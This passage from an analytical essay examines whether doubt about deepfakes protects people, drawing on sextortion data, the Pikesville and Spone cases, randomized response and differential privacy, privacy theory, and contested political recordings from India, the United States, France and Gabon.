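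Fabricated images widen the group at risk. Wolbers and colleagues found that 25.1% of teenagers who had ever shared intimate material had experienced sextortion, compared with 6.1% of those who had not. Some in the second group may have been filmed secretly, and others faced a bluff or a fake. If Johnson's hunch is right and people send more nude pictures because they feel able to deny them, more people will join the group in which sextortion was about four times as common. Sharing may not explain the whole difference, since teenagers who share images also tend to differ in other ways, but the extra risk could easily cancel the benefit of being able to deny that a picture is real.

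Blackmailers can also use fake sexual images to obtain genuine ones. In 2023, the FBI warned in *Malicious Actors Manipulating Photos and Videos to Create Explicit Content* that more victims were reporting fakes made from their social media pictures or from video calls. The offenders typically wanted money or genuine sexual images. A teenager who sends a genuine picture to stop a fake from spreading gives the blackmailer much stronger material, probably along with the messages in which she agreed to send it.

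NCMEC received more than 50,000 reports of financial sextortion in 2025, up from more than 36,000 in 2024. Most victims are teenage boys, and NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* notes that at least three dozen boys in the United States have killed themselves after this crime. The threat alone did them greater harm than any in the illustration above.

Offenders have also become quicker. An NCMEC official told Axios (*AI's darkest turn*, 2025) that the blackmail of children, which had previously taken days or even years, sped up sharply from late 2023. In the Australian survey, 46% of victims received the first threat within a day of first contact. A 15-year-old threatened that quickly is unlikely to consider how many classmates would believe a picture.

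These trends do not prove that forgery caused the rise. A 2024 law requires American platforms to report online enticement of children, a category that includes sextortion, so part of the increase may be better reporting. Organised crime groups have also found sextortion profitable, and they can do it with real pictures that victims send to a fake account.

The figures do count against Johnson's prediction that blackmail would become impossible. Deepfakes became much better known between 2022 and 2025, but blackmailers did not give up. If the NCMEC reports reflect a real one-year increase of about 39%, the share of people who believe such images would have had to fall from 95% to about 63% that year to keep the expected loss constant, using the illustrative values above. A fall that large in one year seems unlikely.

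### Whether anyone believes the victim

No study appears to measure how often people believe a victim who says an intimate image is fake, whether the denial is true or false. The protective argument depends most on this number.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Ayyub's family believed her, but they knew her and she was telling the truth. In the bribery experiment by Reitinger and colleagues, mock jurors mostly still believed a screenshot after a bare denial, although they knew screenshots can be forged. This may not apply to an intimate picture of a classmate, but it casts some doubt on Wells's inference that if everyone knows about forgery, nobody will believe a particular image.

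The victim's relationship to the blackmailer also affects whether a denial is believable. A third of the victims in Thorn's survey knew the offender offline, often as a current or former partner. Friends who know the two were a couple have a reason to think a video is real, and a denial doesn't remove that reason. Victims of a stranger overseas are in a better position to deny it, because nobody they know has a reason to trust the sender.

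Many victims never make a denial at all. Thorn found that 16% had told nobody what had happened. To deny an image, victims also have to raise it with the people they most want to keep it from, often before those people have seen it. A teenager who warns her parents that a fake nude is coming has already suffered some of the embarrassment the blackmailer threatened.

The FBI tells victims to keep the messages and usernames and report the crime, and NCMEC tells children to get help before deciding whether to pay. Neither relies on the victim denying that the images are real. NCMEC's Take It Down service computes a digital fingerprint of an image so that participating platforms can find and remove copies. In 2025 it received more than 130,000 requests, covering over 273,000 images and videos. The service works the same way for real and fabricated images, so victims do not have to prove that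 an image is fake.

The law is moving in the same direction. The American Take It Down Act of 2025, which shares the service's name, makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, whether authentic or AI-generated, and requires platforms to remove them on request. Mahr doubts that such laws are enough, because prosecutions remain rare, offenders are hard to identify, and copies reappear on other sites. But a remedy that ignores authenticity can reduce H, which doubt hardly affects, and unlike deniability, it does not require the woman with the real video to lie.

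### A true denial in Pikesville

An enemy can also use a fabricated recording to harm a private person without blackmailing them. In January 2024, an audio clip spread among parents and pupils at Pikesville High School, near Baltimore, Maryland. In it, a voice that sounded like the principal, Eric Eiswert, made racist remarks about Black pupils and insulted the area's Jewish community. Eiswert denied saying these things, and the head of his union said publicly that the clip was AI-generated.

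Many people did not accept this. The clip sounded like a secretly recorded private conversation, and the voice mentioned staff members. Eiswert went on leave while the school district investigated, and he received so many threats that police guarded his house.

In April 2024, police arrested the school's athletic director, alleging that he had made the clip to retaliate against Eiswert for looking into his possible misuse of school money. One forensic analyst found traces of AI generation, with background noise added afterwards, and another concluded that someone had joined several recordings. Detectives also traced the email account that had first sent the clip to teachers. One of those teachers had passed it to a pupil she expected to spread it. In 2025 the athletic director entered an Alford plea to a charge of disrupting school activities, meaning he did not admit guilt but accepted that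 prosecutors had enough evidence to convict him. He was sentenced to four months in jail.

By January 2024 almost everyone involved would have heard of voice cloning, and Eiswert had a union to speak for him. He correctly said how the clip had been faked, but his denial was not enough to clear him. Evidence about who sent the clip and why helped to do so, but it took three months to emerge, and by then much of the damage was done. He later became the principal of a different school.

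The case shows that B can be large for an ordinary person even when the recording is false. It does not show what share of the community believed the clip, since those who doubted it had less reason to post. Without public awareness of deepfakes, the police might have taken longer, or the school district might have dismissed him at once.

### An unproven forgery in Pennsylvania

In Pennsylvania, the authorities made the opposite mistake. In March 2021, the district attorney of Bucks County publicly accused Raffaela Spone, the mother of a teenage cheerleader, of harassing girls from her daughter's squad. He said she had manipulated images to make the girls appear naked, drinking or vaping, and had sent them anonymously to the coaches. News organisations around the world reported that a "cheerleader mom" had made deepfakes, and strangers sent her abuse and threats. Spone denied forging anything.

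The best-known item in the Spone case was a short video in which a girl seemed to be vaping. The girl and her family said it was fake, and the police accepted this without a proper forensic test. Specialists in synthetic media who later watched the clip thought it was very probably real, because vapour and a hand passed in front of the girl's face, and the face-swapping software of the time handled such obstructions badly. Within months prosecutors acknowledged that they could not show the video was a deepfake and dropped that claim. A jury convicted Spone in 2022 of harassing three girls with anonymous messages, but the prosecution did not argue at the trial that she had fabricated a video.

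Nobody has established beyond doubt how the clip was made. The squad might have dropped the girl for vaping. If the clip was real, as the specialists thought, this is a rare documented case in which people believed a private person who called a damaging recording fake. She would then have received roughly the protection that Gravity_Horse and Johnson had predicted, with official support.

The claim that the video was fake also shifted the blame onto someone else. If a recording is fake, somebody must have forged it, and listeners will usually want to know who. The police suspected Spone, who may well have behaved badly in other ways, and this made the more serious accusation of forgery easy to believe. She then had to defend herself against it, and proving that she had not altered a video was about as hard for her as it was for Eiswert to prove that he had not spoken the words attributed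 to him.

The same thing could happen to the woman in the blackmail example. If she tells her colleagues that her former partner fabricated the video, she accuses him of something that is now a crime in many places. Few people would feel sorry for him if he were blackmailing her. But someone else could leak the video, perhaps a thief who copied it from a stolen phone, and then her false denial could send the police after an innocent man.

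## Surveillance and what privacy theory says about doubt

A person is watched when others collect information about her, and exposed when that information reaches people she did not want to have it. Doubt about recordings can reduce the harm of exposure, because it changes what an audience believes, but it does much less about the harm of being watched. A blackmailer hurts his victim by showing a recording to somebody else, or by threatening to, but a security service or an employer can use a recording without showing it to anyone.

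### What the watcher already knows

In *The End of Video as Evidence of Anything*, Kevin Kelly recalls arguing, as photographs became unreliable, that people could believe an image only if they trusted its source. An agency that hid the microphone already knows the source. Suppose a member of the public gives a secretly recorded conversation a likelihood ratio of 10, and an analyst who knows which microphone it came from gives it 1,000. If both initially saw a 10% chance that the conversation took place, the member of the public is now 53% sure that it did, and the analyst is 99% sure. Better forgery software makes the member of the public less sure but hardly affects the analyst's confidence.

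The agency shares the public's doubts about material it did not record, such as a clip from an informant, but it can often check the clip against other records. Brunton and Nissenbaum's *The Fantasy of Opting Out* follows an ordinary city resident through her day. Cameras film her in the lift, at the cash machine and on the train, and her phone logs her position as it looks for a signal. Her subway pass and office badge record where she is when her phone has no reception, and spikes in her electricity use can show when she is at home making coffee.

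Many different organisations keep these records, so a forger who wanted to place her at a secret meeting would have to alter several of them. UnHerd's *Progressive surveillance?* (2018) imagined defending against fakes in this way, with cheap cameras on many separate networks covering all public space, and accepted that this would end anonymity there.

Watchers can also do a lot of harm without making recordings public. Brunton and Nissenbaum point out that those who know about people can refuse them jobs, credit or housing and restrict their movements. A rejected applicant may never learn that a recording exists, and then she can't deny it. This weakens the hope that deepfakes would let people talk freely again. Someone who keeps quiet because an agency may be listening still has that reason after the public stops believing recordings.

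Sometimes an agency does have to persuade others. A prosecutor needs to convince a judge, and officials who leak a dissident's private conversation to disgrace her need the public to think it is real. In these cases, the possibility of forgery may protect the person under surveillance. It offers less protection where the government can imprison people without a proper trial, because such a government has few people to persuade, and its citizens also have the most to fear from surveillance.

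### Deniability by design

Stanley Warner's *Randomized Response* (1965) describes a survey method that protects respondents' privacy even from the interviewer. It was designed for surveys in which people may lie or refuse to answer when a question is embarrassing. The interviewer gives the respondent a spinner that points to one group, such as people who have taken drugs, with probability p, and otherwise to everyone else. The respondent spins it out of the interviewer's sight and says only whether it points to the group they belong to.

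In a simpler version with coins, a respondent who is asked whether they have taken drugs tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has taken drugs therefore says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4, or 3/4, while someone who has not says it with probability 1/4, only because of the second toss. A "yes" is three times as likely from a drug user as from a non-user, so an employer who had thought drug use 10% likely should raise that estimate to 25% after seeing a "yes".

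The survey can still measure how common drug use is. If a share π of the population has taken drugs, the expected share of "yes" answers is

y = (3/4)π + (1/4)(1 − π) = 1/4 + π/2

This gives π = 2(y − 1/4), the formula Bogomolny derives in *How to Ask an Embarrassing Question*. If 40% say yes, the true rate is about 30%. Out of 1,000 respondents, about 225 drug users and 175 others say yes, and the researcher can't tell them apart.

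Warner's spinner gives the same probabilities when p is 3/4. It is less precise than direct questioning, and he calculated that it would need about 400 participants to match the precision of 100 honest answers to a direct question. The loss of precision is often worth accepting. In one of his examples, 60% of people belong to the sensitive group and 30% of those deny it when asked directly. A direct survey would then report about 42%, however many people it covered. With 1,000 respondents and p at 0.7, the randomized method has about a twentieth of the direct survey's mean squared error, provided everyone trusts the spinner enough to follow the rules.

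DRZE's *Randomized response* describes a survey on doping that used birthdays instead of coins. Participants whose mothers were born between January and April were told to say yes regardless, and the others were told to answer truthfully. About a third of birthdays fall in those months, so the ratio for a "yes" is again roughly 3. But a "no" in this version clears the participant completely, which gives someone who has doped a reason to break the rules and say no.

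Computer scientists later generalised the idea. In 2006, Cynthia Dwork, who had helped write the 1997 paper on deniable encryption, and three colleagues defined what became known as differential privacy. Take two sets of data, D and D′, that differ only in one person's information. A randomized method M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

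The number e^ε is the largest likelihood ratio that any result can have as evidence about one person. For the coin method it is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. The protection weakens with repetition, because each new answer with fresh coin tosses multiplies the ratio. Three "yes" answers to the same question together have a ratio of 27, which raises a 10% suspicion to 75%.

Deepfakes create doubt without this control. The coins give every respondent the same known ratio, while the ratio for a recording depends on how often forgers target the person in it, which nobody knows. The survey researcher also knows how many false "yes" answers to expect and can subtract them, but nobody knows how many fakes to subtract from a collection of police videos to find out how many beatings took place.

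Timing matters even more for surveillance. The coins add doubt before the interviewer hears the answer, so the interviewer never learns the truth. But doubt about a recording arises after a camera has recorded what happened, so it protects people only from those who see the recording later.

Designed deniability also reduces accountability. The same survey could show that 30% of a city's police officers had hit a prisoner, but it would protect each of them from being identified. That loss of accountability seems acceptable for finding out about a problem that officers would otherwise hide, but the survey would be a bad way to investigate a particular beating.

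### Who should know what

Deciding when deniability is desirable requires some account of who ought to know what. One widely used account is Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critique, calls it perhaps the dominant theory of privacy among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argued that people should gather and share information in ways that fit the norms of the setting it belongs to. On this view, surveillance can violate privacy even on a public street.

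*Countering Privacy Nihilism* (Engelmann and Nissenbaum, 2025) lists five things that a privacy norm must specify. The table applies them to the blackmailed woman and the police commander.

| | Intimate video | Video of the beating |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The woman | The commander and the prisoner |
| Sender | Her former partner | A bystander |
| Recipient | Her colleagues | A court or police inspectorate |
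| Type of information | Her sex life | How an officer treats a prisoner |
| Transmission principle (the terms on which information passes) | He had it in confidence | The bystander promised nobody secrecy |

Engelmann and Nissenbaum consider a norm legitimate if it supports the purposes and values of its setting. Couples need to be able to trust each other, so the partner should not send the video. Lawful policing requires that people outside the station can learn about beatings, so the bystander should be free to send hers. The theory therefore distinguishes the two cases regardless of whether anyone believes either video. It also covers the prisoner, who may want a court, but not the whole internet, to see his humiliation.

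Doubt about recordings applies regardless of any of the five. If the woman's denial works, her colleagues have still received and watched the video, although they learn less from it. If the commander's denial works, the inspectorate loses information it ought to have had. Widespread fakes therefore make both proper and improper flows of information less informative, without restoring the proper ones. They also add false images of people who never filmed anything.

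In *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI*, Jain, Hitzig and Mishkin (2023) extend the theory to such falsehoods. They suggest that disinformation violates a norm of truthfulness that governs most communication. They also treat authenticity and privacy as "two sides of the same coin", because people who cannot tell where a message came from cannot settle on norms for protecting it. A man who receives an intimate picture of a colleague may not know whether she published it herself, a thief leaked it or a stranger generated it, so he may not know what he would be doing to her by passing it on.

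Jain and colleagues recommend deniable messages, among other remedies. These fit contextual integrity well, since the proof of who sent them stays with the intended recipient. Deepfakes often create doubt for the wrong person. A mother who gets an urgent call in her son's voice should be able to recognise him, but she can no longer rely on the voice, while a spy who has tapped her phone knows which number the call came from. Jain and colleagues suggest that families use shared memories as passwords.

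*What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) objects that a theory built on norms cannot condemn a practice once it has become established. If people get used to cameras in every lift, the theory would seem to make the cameras acceptable. Engelmann and Nissenbaum's test of legitimacy partly answers this, because a common practice may still undermine the purposes of its setting. But people disagree about those purposes. A police union and a prisoners' charity would probably differ on what policing is for, and so on who should see the bystander's video.

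### Fakes as camouflage

Nissenbaum has also defended a use of false information that she and Finn Brunton call obfuscation, which means producing noise that resembles a real signal to make a collection of data harder to exploit. TrackMeNot, a browser extension she helped develop, sends fake searches to hide the real ones. English farm labourers in the 1830s similarly signed threatening letters "Captain Swing", a collective name that made it hard to pin an act on one person. *Vernacular Resistance to Data Collection and Analysis*, an earlier paper by Brunton and Nissenbaum, adds that obfuscation can be useful even if it only makes separating bad data from good slower or more expensive.

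Deepfakes can give people this kind of cover against only some forms of surveillance. TrackMeNot works because real and fake searches reach the search company through the same channel. Fake videos can likewise confuse a company that gathers pictures from the internet, but they do not get into the footage from an agency's own camera.

People who use TrackMeNot also choose their own decoys, and a fake search for gardening tools harms nobody. A woman who feared a leak could publish fake intimate videos of herself in advance, but each one might bring the humiliation and harassment she was trying to avoid. Other people usually make such fakes, without asking whether she wants the deniability they provide.

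*Privacy's Trust Gap*, a review of Brunton and Nissenbaum's book on the subject, calls obfuscation a "weapon of the weak" but says that it can offer at most a second-best kind of privacy. The best kind would come from rules and designs that make it safe for others to hold personal data. The powerful also use obfuscation. Brunton and Nissenbaum's own examples include lawyers who hand over huge numbers of documents to hide one damaging detail. A ministry could do something similar by releasing 50 fake versions of a leaked recording. If the defence works by increasing the resources needed to find the truth, it works better against a local newspaper than against a security service.

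### Watching the watchers

The physicist and novelist David Brin proposed nearly the opposite remedy in his 1998 book *The Transparent Society*. He accepted that cameras would spread and argued that citizens should be able to watch the powerful as closely as the powerful watch them. In Econlib's summary, he believes liberty flourishes when the state is accountable rather than weak.

Brin does not want to abolish privacy. His *In Defense of a Transparent Society* (2008) compares society to a restaurant. Diners rarely eavesdrop in an open room because others would catch them. If paper screens separated the tables, people could listen through them unnoticed. Brin concludes that people protect their privacy best when they can see who is spying on them.

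Brin was replying to Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, who had attacked the idea in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* (2008). Schneier argued that the same information is more useful to someone who already has power. A police officer who sees a driver's identity card can search databases and put the driver on a watch list, while a driver who sees the officer's card can do nothing comparable. Schneier therefore wanted openness for governments and privacy for ordinary people. Brin asked who would decide which people counted as powerful, and suspected that powerful people would make that decision themselves.

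Both men supported citizens who film the police, and one of Schneier's examples shows what such citizens would lose if recordings were doubted. In 2005, New York police arrested 17-year-old Erik Crespo over a shooting in a lift, which a surveillance camera had captured. A detective later swore that he had never questioned Crespo, but Crespo had secretly recorded the interrogation on an MP3 player. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years in prison instead of 15, and a grand jury indicted the detective for perjury.

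If voice cloning had existed in 2005, the detective could have said that Crespo's family faked the audio. Crespo could have said the same about the surveillance footage, but less plausibly, because an established camera system usually has records of where its footage came from and who handled it, while a teenager's MP3 player does not. Doubt would probably have damaged the recording of the detective more than the recording of the shooting. Brookings' *The threat posed by deepfakes to marginalized communities* makes the same point about groups whose accounts society is already less likely to believe.

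This is a serious problem for the view that doubt defends the weak. A police department can act on what its own cameras show, but a citizen with a video of the police can usually only use it to try to convince somebody. Forgery therefore weakens the citizen's power to expose the police but leaves most of the department's power to watch intact. The view holds up better where the state has to convince an independent audience, as when officials leak a recording to destroy a critic's reputation.

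It is also a problem for Brin, whose mutual transparency depends on the public believing what citizens record. He could answer that more cameras would help, since a second bystander's footage could support the first. That may be right on the street, but an interrogation room usually has only the cameras the police allow, unless the suspect has hidden one.

### Recording everything as an alibi

People who fear fakes may start recording themselves. In *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron predicted that companies would sell "immutable life logs", tamper-proof records of where a customer went and what they did and said. If a deepfake appeared, the company would certify an alibi and quickly send it to social media platforms. Chesney and Citron expected politicians and celebrities to pay for this, and employers to require it of some staff, partly because the same logs would reveal misconduct.

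Phones already record their own location, but that proves only where the phone was, not what its owner said. A log of one evening can refute a video that supposedly shows that evening. But to refute an undated clip of a private conversation, Eric Eiswert, the school principal in Pikesville, would have needed audio of every conversation in which he might have said those words. Some American states forbid recording a conversation unless everyone in it agrees, which may limit what life-logging companies can offer.

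Once many people keep such logs, others may find it hard to refuse. Chesney and Citron cite the law professor Scott Peppet's warning about an "unraveling" of privacy, in which people who keep their privacy look as if they have something to hide. Simple arithmetic supports his warning. Suppose a share s of innocent people can produce a log that clears them, and no guilty person can. A guilty person is then 1/(1 − s) times as likely as an innocent one to have no such log. If viewers think a man is 53% likely to be guilty after seeing a recording, and then learn that he has no log, they should raise their estimate to 69% if half of innocent people keep logs, and to 92% if 90% do. This is so even if he kept no log only because he wanted privacy.

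Organisations have a similar reason to record more. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) argues that greater deniability creates an incentive to collect data more broadly. For example, a bank whose customers might deny giving instructions that were recorded has a reason to keep their location and typing patterns as well.

The company that stored the logs would have what Chesney and Citron, borrowing from the law professor Paul Ohm, call a "database of ruin". The company might be tempted to sell access to parts of it, and the police would want access too. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court required a warrant for records of a phone's past locations, and Chesney and Citron think the same reasoning would probably apply to life logs. But investigators with a warrant for one crime could discover others, along with lawful secrets they could use to pressure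 the suspect or the suspect's friends.

Chesney and Citron did not claim that this future was certain, and they thought life logs might do more good than harm if laws strictly controlled access to them. But they urged caution, partly because no one could fully opt out. A woman who refused to log her life would still appear in her colleagues' logs whenever she spoke to them.

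## Contested recordings of politicians and armed forces

Politicians have now made the kind of denial that Chesney and Citron described only as a hypothetical in 2019. In four of the five cases below, a minister or president said that a recording or set of images was, or might be, AI-generated. In the fifth and oldest case, people doubted the authenticity of a video that a government had itself released.

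### The Thiagarajan tapes

In April 2023, Palanivel Thiagarajan was finance minister of the southern Indian state of Tamil Nadu and belonged to its ruling party, the DMK. That month K. Annamalai, the state leader of the BJP, India's ruling party, released a poor-quality 26-second audio clip in which a voice like Thiagarajan's accused DMK members of illegally amassing $3.6 billion. A few days later Annamalai released a clearer, 56-second clip in which the voice criticised the DMK and praised the BJP.

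Thiagarajan denied both clips. He called the short one fabricated and machine-generated, and The South First's *PTR responds* (2023) reports that he attached two technical analyses to his statement. He answered the longer clip with a video of nearly five minutes in which, according to ThePrint's *In Round 2 of PTR's battle of viral audio clips*, he cited known deepfakes of Barack Obama, Donald Trump and an Indian member of parliament. These examples show that forgery is possible, but he could have cited them just as easily if the voice on the clip were his. The BJP suggested a forensic test.

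Journalists at the news site Rest of World sent two disputed clips to the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force while reporting *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes* (2023). WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, runs the Force, which puts reporters and fact-checkers in touch with forensic experts. Three teams examined the files.

| Team | 26-second clip | 56-second clip |
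|---|---|---|
| DeepMedia, a detection company | Inconclusive because of noise | Authentic, with 87% confidence from its software |
| University of Naples Federico II | Matched his voice at first, then drifted, perhaps because of noise | Authentic throughout |
| Reality Defender, a detection company | Very likely fake | Likely authentic |

The Naples team compared the clips with 50 minutes of clean audio from three of Thiagarajan's speeches. Few private citizens have that much publicly available audio for an expert to use.

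Nobody could authenticate the clip that contained the corruption allegation. The tests therefore did not refute Thiagarajan's more important denial, but they were strong evidence against the less important one. It is hard to say whether the longer clip makes the shorter one more likely to be real. Annamalai released both, so if one is real, he may have had a real source for the other. But someone trying to pass off a fake might also have paired it with a genuine recording.

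The tests of the longer clip are good evidence but not proof. If DeepMedia's 87% is well calibrated and assumes even prior odds, it implies a likelihood ratio of about 6.7, which would raise a 10% belief to 43%. The other two teams' agreement should raise it further, though all three examined the same file and could have made the same mistake. One of DeepMedia's reasons is also less convincing now, namely its chief executive's argument that no speech generator of the time could easily produce English in a southern Indian accent at that quality.

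Nobody published the original file or admitted to making the recording, as Thiagarajan pointed out. A test for AI can suggest that a voice is real, but it cannot restore what an editor may have cut from the conversation. A similar dispute arose in April 2024 over audio of Nara Bhuvaneswari, the wife of another Indian politician, supposedly insulting Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste system. NewsMeter's *Bhuvaneswari's Audio* (2024) reports that two analyses ruled out AI and that the source remained unknown, but such analyses would not rule out a human impersonator.

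In May 2023 Tamil Nadu's chief minister, M. K. Stalin, moved Thiagarajan from finance to information technology, which many observers saw as a demotion. Stalin did not say that the tapes were the reason, and Thiagarajan stayed in the cabinet. His denial may have helped him stay, because party leaders who privately thought the voice was his could keep him without defending the remarks. But they might have kept him anyway, and the independent test results came out only after the reshuffle.

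### A bag from a White House window

On September 1, 2025, a video circulated that seemed to show someone throwing a small black bag and a long white object from an upstairs window of the White House. The press team told several news outlets that the video showed "a contractor who was doing regular maintenance while the President was gone". When reporters asked Trump about it hours later, he said it had "got to be fake" (Associated Press story in Newsday, 2025) and called it "probably AI-generated" (Bennett, 2025).

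Trump gave a reason that others could check, saying that the White House windows are sealed and weigh about 600 pounds each. Michelle Obama said on television in 2015 that the windows did not open, but this supports him only weakly, because a maintenance worker may be able to open a window that the residents can't. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, found that the shadows were physically consistent, including the falling bag's. He saw none of the usual signs of AI in the waving flags and found no watermark of the kind that some generators insert.

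The press team's explanation is stronger evidence than any of this, because the president's staff had no obvious motive to confirm a fake and could ask the contractor. The White House did not answer a question about the contradiction.

Little came of the episode, because the video showed nothing that Trump had to answer for. He may not have been lying. If the press team was right, he was away when it happened, and he may have sincerely believed that the windows could not open. The episode is better known for what he said next: "If something happens that's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame AI." He also said more than once that fake videos were one of the bad sides of the technology, so this could have been a joke about a problem he had just described. But the remark shows that he understood how a politician could use the excuse.

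### The school in Minab

Ten months later, reporters asked him about the American strike on the school in Minab in February 2026. Visual evidence of the strike included a video of a missile hitting the compound, photographs of missile fragments and pictures of the graves. Casualty figures vary. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the local prosecutor's final count as 156 dead, including 120 pupils.

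Trump's account of the strike changed several times, and for months it did not involve AI. In early March he said Iran had done it. When reporters said the missile in the video was a Tomahawk, he suggested that Iran might have some. According to Mediaite's *'Why Are You the Only Person Saying This?'*, when a reporter asked why nobody else in his government was saying this, he replied, "Because I just don't know enough about it." By June he was saying that mistakes happen in war.

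Trump raised the possibility of AI in a Fox News interview on July 14. The interviewer, Trey Yingst, mentioned images of fragments that appeared to come from American Tomahawks and asked whether old intelligence or a mistake could have led to the strike. According to Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026) of the interview, Trump answered that it could, "but it's also possible that those images that you have are AI generated". He did not say that the images were fake, but he added that he did not think there could be a conclusive report.

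Opposition accounts called the photograph of the graves AI-generated, and an X user said in a viral post that footage of the ruined school came from the 2014 attack in Peshawar, Pakistan. Anyone could check the second claim against footage of the Peshawar attack, and DW found that the Minab video was genuine.

Independent researchers had tested the missile video within days. The online research group Bellingcat worked out where it was filmed, and details such as the sign at a clinic entrance matched the compound. OPB's *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (2026) adds that AI-generated clips from this war typically lacked such local detail unless they showed a famous landmark. A more careful forger could have copied the sign from photographs of the street, but could not easily have altered the commercial satellite pictures, which showed damage to seven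 buildings.

Trevor Ball, a Bellingcat researcher, identified the missile as a Tomahawk, which only the United States was known to have in this war. Newsday (2026) reports that the American military had released a photograph of a destroyer firing a Tomahawk that day, and that the destroyer belonged to a group of ships within range of the school. PolitiFact reports that *The New York Times*, the Associated Press and CNN also examined satellite images, videos and military statements and found that the United States was probably responsible.

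In July, the research group Forensic Architecture published a longer reconstruction, which its assistant director of research, Samaneh Moafi, described in Democracy Now!'s *Trump Says Images of Bombed Iran School Could Be "AI"* (2026). The group used years of satellite images to show that the building had been a school for over a decade. By 2018 its walls were blue and pink, to mark the boys' and girls' sections. The researchers then built a three-dimensional model of the interior from pictures on the school's website, some taken weeks before the strike, and found no hidden military use in any room.

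Moafi also explained that the images showing a Tomahawk come from a second wave of strikes, after families and rescuers had arrived. These images do not by themselves show what hit the school in the first wave. Pointing this out would have been a better defense of the military than saying that the pictures might be AI-generated.

Even if every photograph of a fragment had been forged, Trump's suggestion that AI might be involved would have failed, because the best evidence was the military's own preliminary inquiry and its record of where it fired. On March 11, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cited two American officials who said the inquiry had found the United States responsible. The inquiry traced the error to a target list that still treated the school as part of a neighbouring military compound. Zhang (2026) points out in *Trump Shrugs Off Minab Strike That Killed Over 100 Children*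 that this finding had been public for months when Trump raised the possibility of AI.

Trump was right that fabricated images of the war were circulating. Full Fact found that a widely shared picture of the Minab burials was AI-generated, and it did not match Iranian state media's images of the graves. PolitiFact reports that Iran's embassy in Austria posted an AI-generated picture of a child's bloody backpack and linked it to the school, where a massacre had in fact taken place.

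These fakes provide very little evidence about whether the strike happened. People made them only because of the strike. Exposing one should make viewers more careful with other pictures that have no known source, but it should hardly change their estimate of whether children died. It has even less bearing on photographs of missile fragments that news organisations examined separately.

Trump had already made both justified and unjustified accusations of this kind. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that in March he accused Iran of using AI to show a successful attack on an American aircraft carrier, and Iranian state media had indeed claimed such an attack. He also said that Iran's "kamikaze boats" did not exist, although Reuters had verified images of boats carrying explosives that appeared to attack two tankers, killing at least one crew member.

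The consequences of the strike have been slow. In July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review of the strike. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and the State Department dismissed the mission's report as not credible. In October, Bloomberg reported that the defence secretary's advisers intended to withhold the Pentagon's own report until after the November 3 elections. According to Crust News' account of the Bloomberg story, the Pentagon report had been nearly finished for months and blames flawed intelligence, old imagery and too much reliance on AI. WOKV reports that senators tried to block most of the defence secretary's travel money until he handed over the unredacted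 investigation.

Doubt about images probably caused none of this delay. The Pentagon held back a document that only it had, and it could have done so even if deepfakes did not exist. Trump's remark may have made the wait seem more reasonable to people who already trusted him, but Congress was asking for the report, which could be written without authenticating a photograph.

### The French riots

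On October 17, 2026, demonstrations in France over school conditions and living costs turned into some of the country's worst urban unrest in years. Donald Trump and Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu linked the violence to immigration and Islamism. Four days later in Qatar, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign leaders of exploiting the riots. He also alleged that AI-generated images had shown events that never took place in France, according to *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026).

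He did not identify the images or explain how anyone had established that they were fake. *Le Monde* did describe apparently AI-generated pictures of a demonstrator dressed as the Pink Panther and of an elderly couple whom rioters had supposedly stripped, and the German broadcaster ZDF examined synthetic and misleading images of the protests. But Reuters documented real clashes and fires, *Le Monde* described livestreamed looting, and footage of people stoning police vehicles drew millions of views.

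Macron was therefore partly right and, judging by his reported words, may have been entirely right. He did not say that the riots were imaginary. But his statement would have been true whichever pictures he meant, so nobody who heard him could tell whether he was disputing one post from Marseille that had 47.8 million views.

A listener who thought Macron was casting doubt on the violence as a whole would have had to believe something much less likely, that all the recordings were fake. If ten recordings came from unconnected people and each had a 50% chance of being fake, the chance that all ten were fake would be less than one in 1,000. This calculation would not apply if one organisation had made them all, but that would be a specific accusation, and Macron would have had to name the organisation.

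There are no known consequences for Macron or anyone he accused. His remarks may have led some people to disbelieve real footage, or kept others from believing the Pink Panther claim. A list of links would still have countered that claim while avoiding most of the doubt about real footage.

### Gabon's New Year address

Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, fell ill on a visit to Saudi Arabia in October 2018 and disappeared from public view. Officials said he was suffering from fatigue, and the vice-president did not say until December that Bongo had had a stroke. At the end of that month, the government released a short New Year address filmed in Morocco, where he was recovering. He looked stiff, seldom blinked and barely moved one arm.

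Some Gabonese concluded that the man in the video was not really Bongo. Bruno Ben Moubamba, a politician who had run against him, called the video a deepfake. On January 7, 2019, a group of soldiers seized the state radio station in the capital, Libreville, and announced that they were taking power. They said the video address made them doubt that Bongo was fit to govern. Loyal forces retook the station within hours and arrested the group's leader.

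Analysts who later examined the video found no sign that it was synthetic, and a stroke would explain most of what had looked wrong. Bongo came home that month and remained president until the army overthrew him in August 2023, after a disputed election.

The soldiers objected to a president who seemed unable to do his job, and an authentic video of a sick man supported that complaint at least as well as a fake one would have. Although people often say that a suspected deepfake caused the coup attempt, suspicion of the video probably added to a distrust that months of official silence had already created. Without the rumour, the soldiers would probably still have attempted the coup, and it would probably still have failed.

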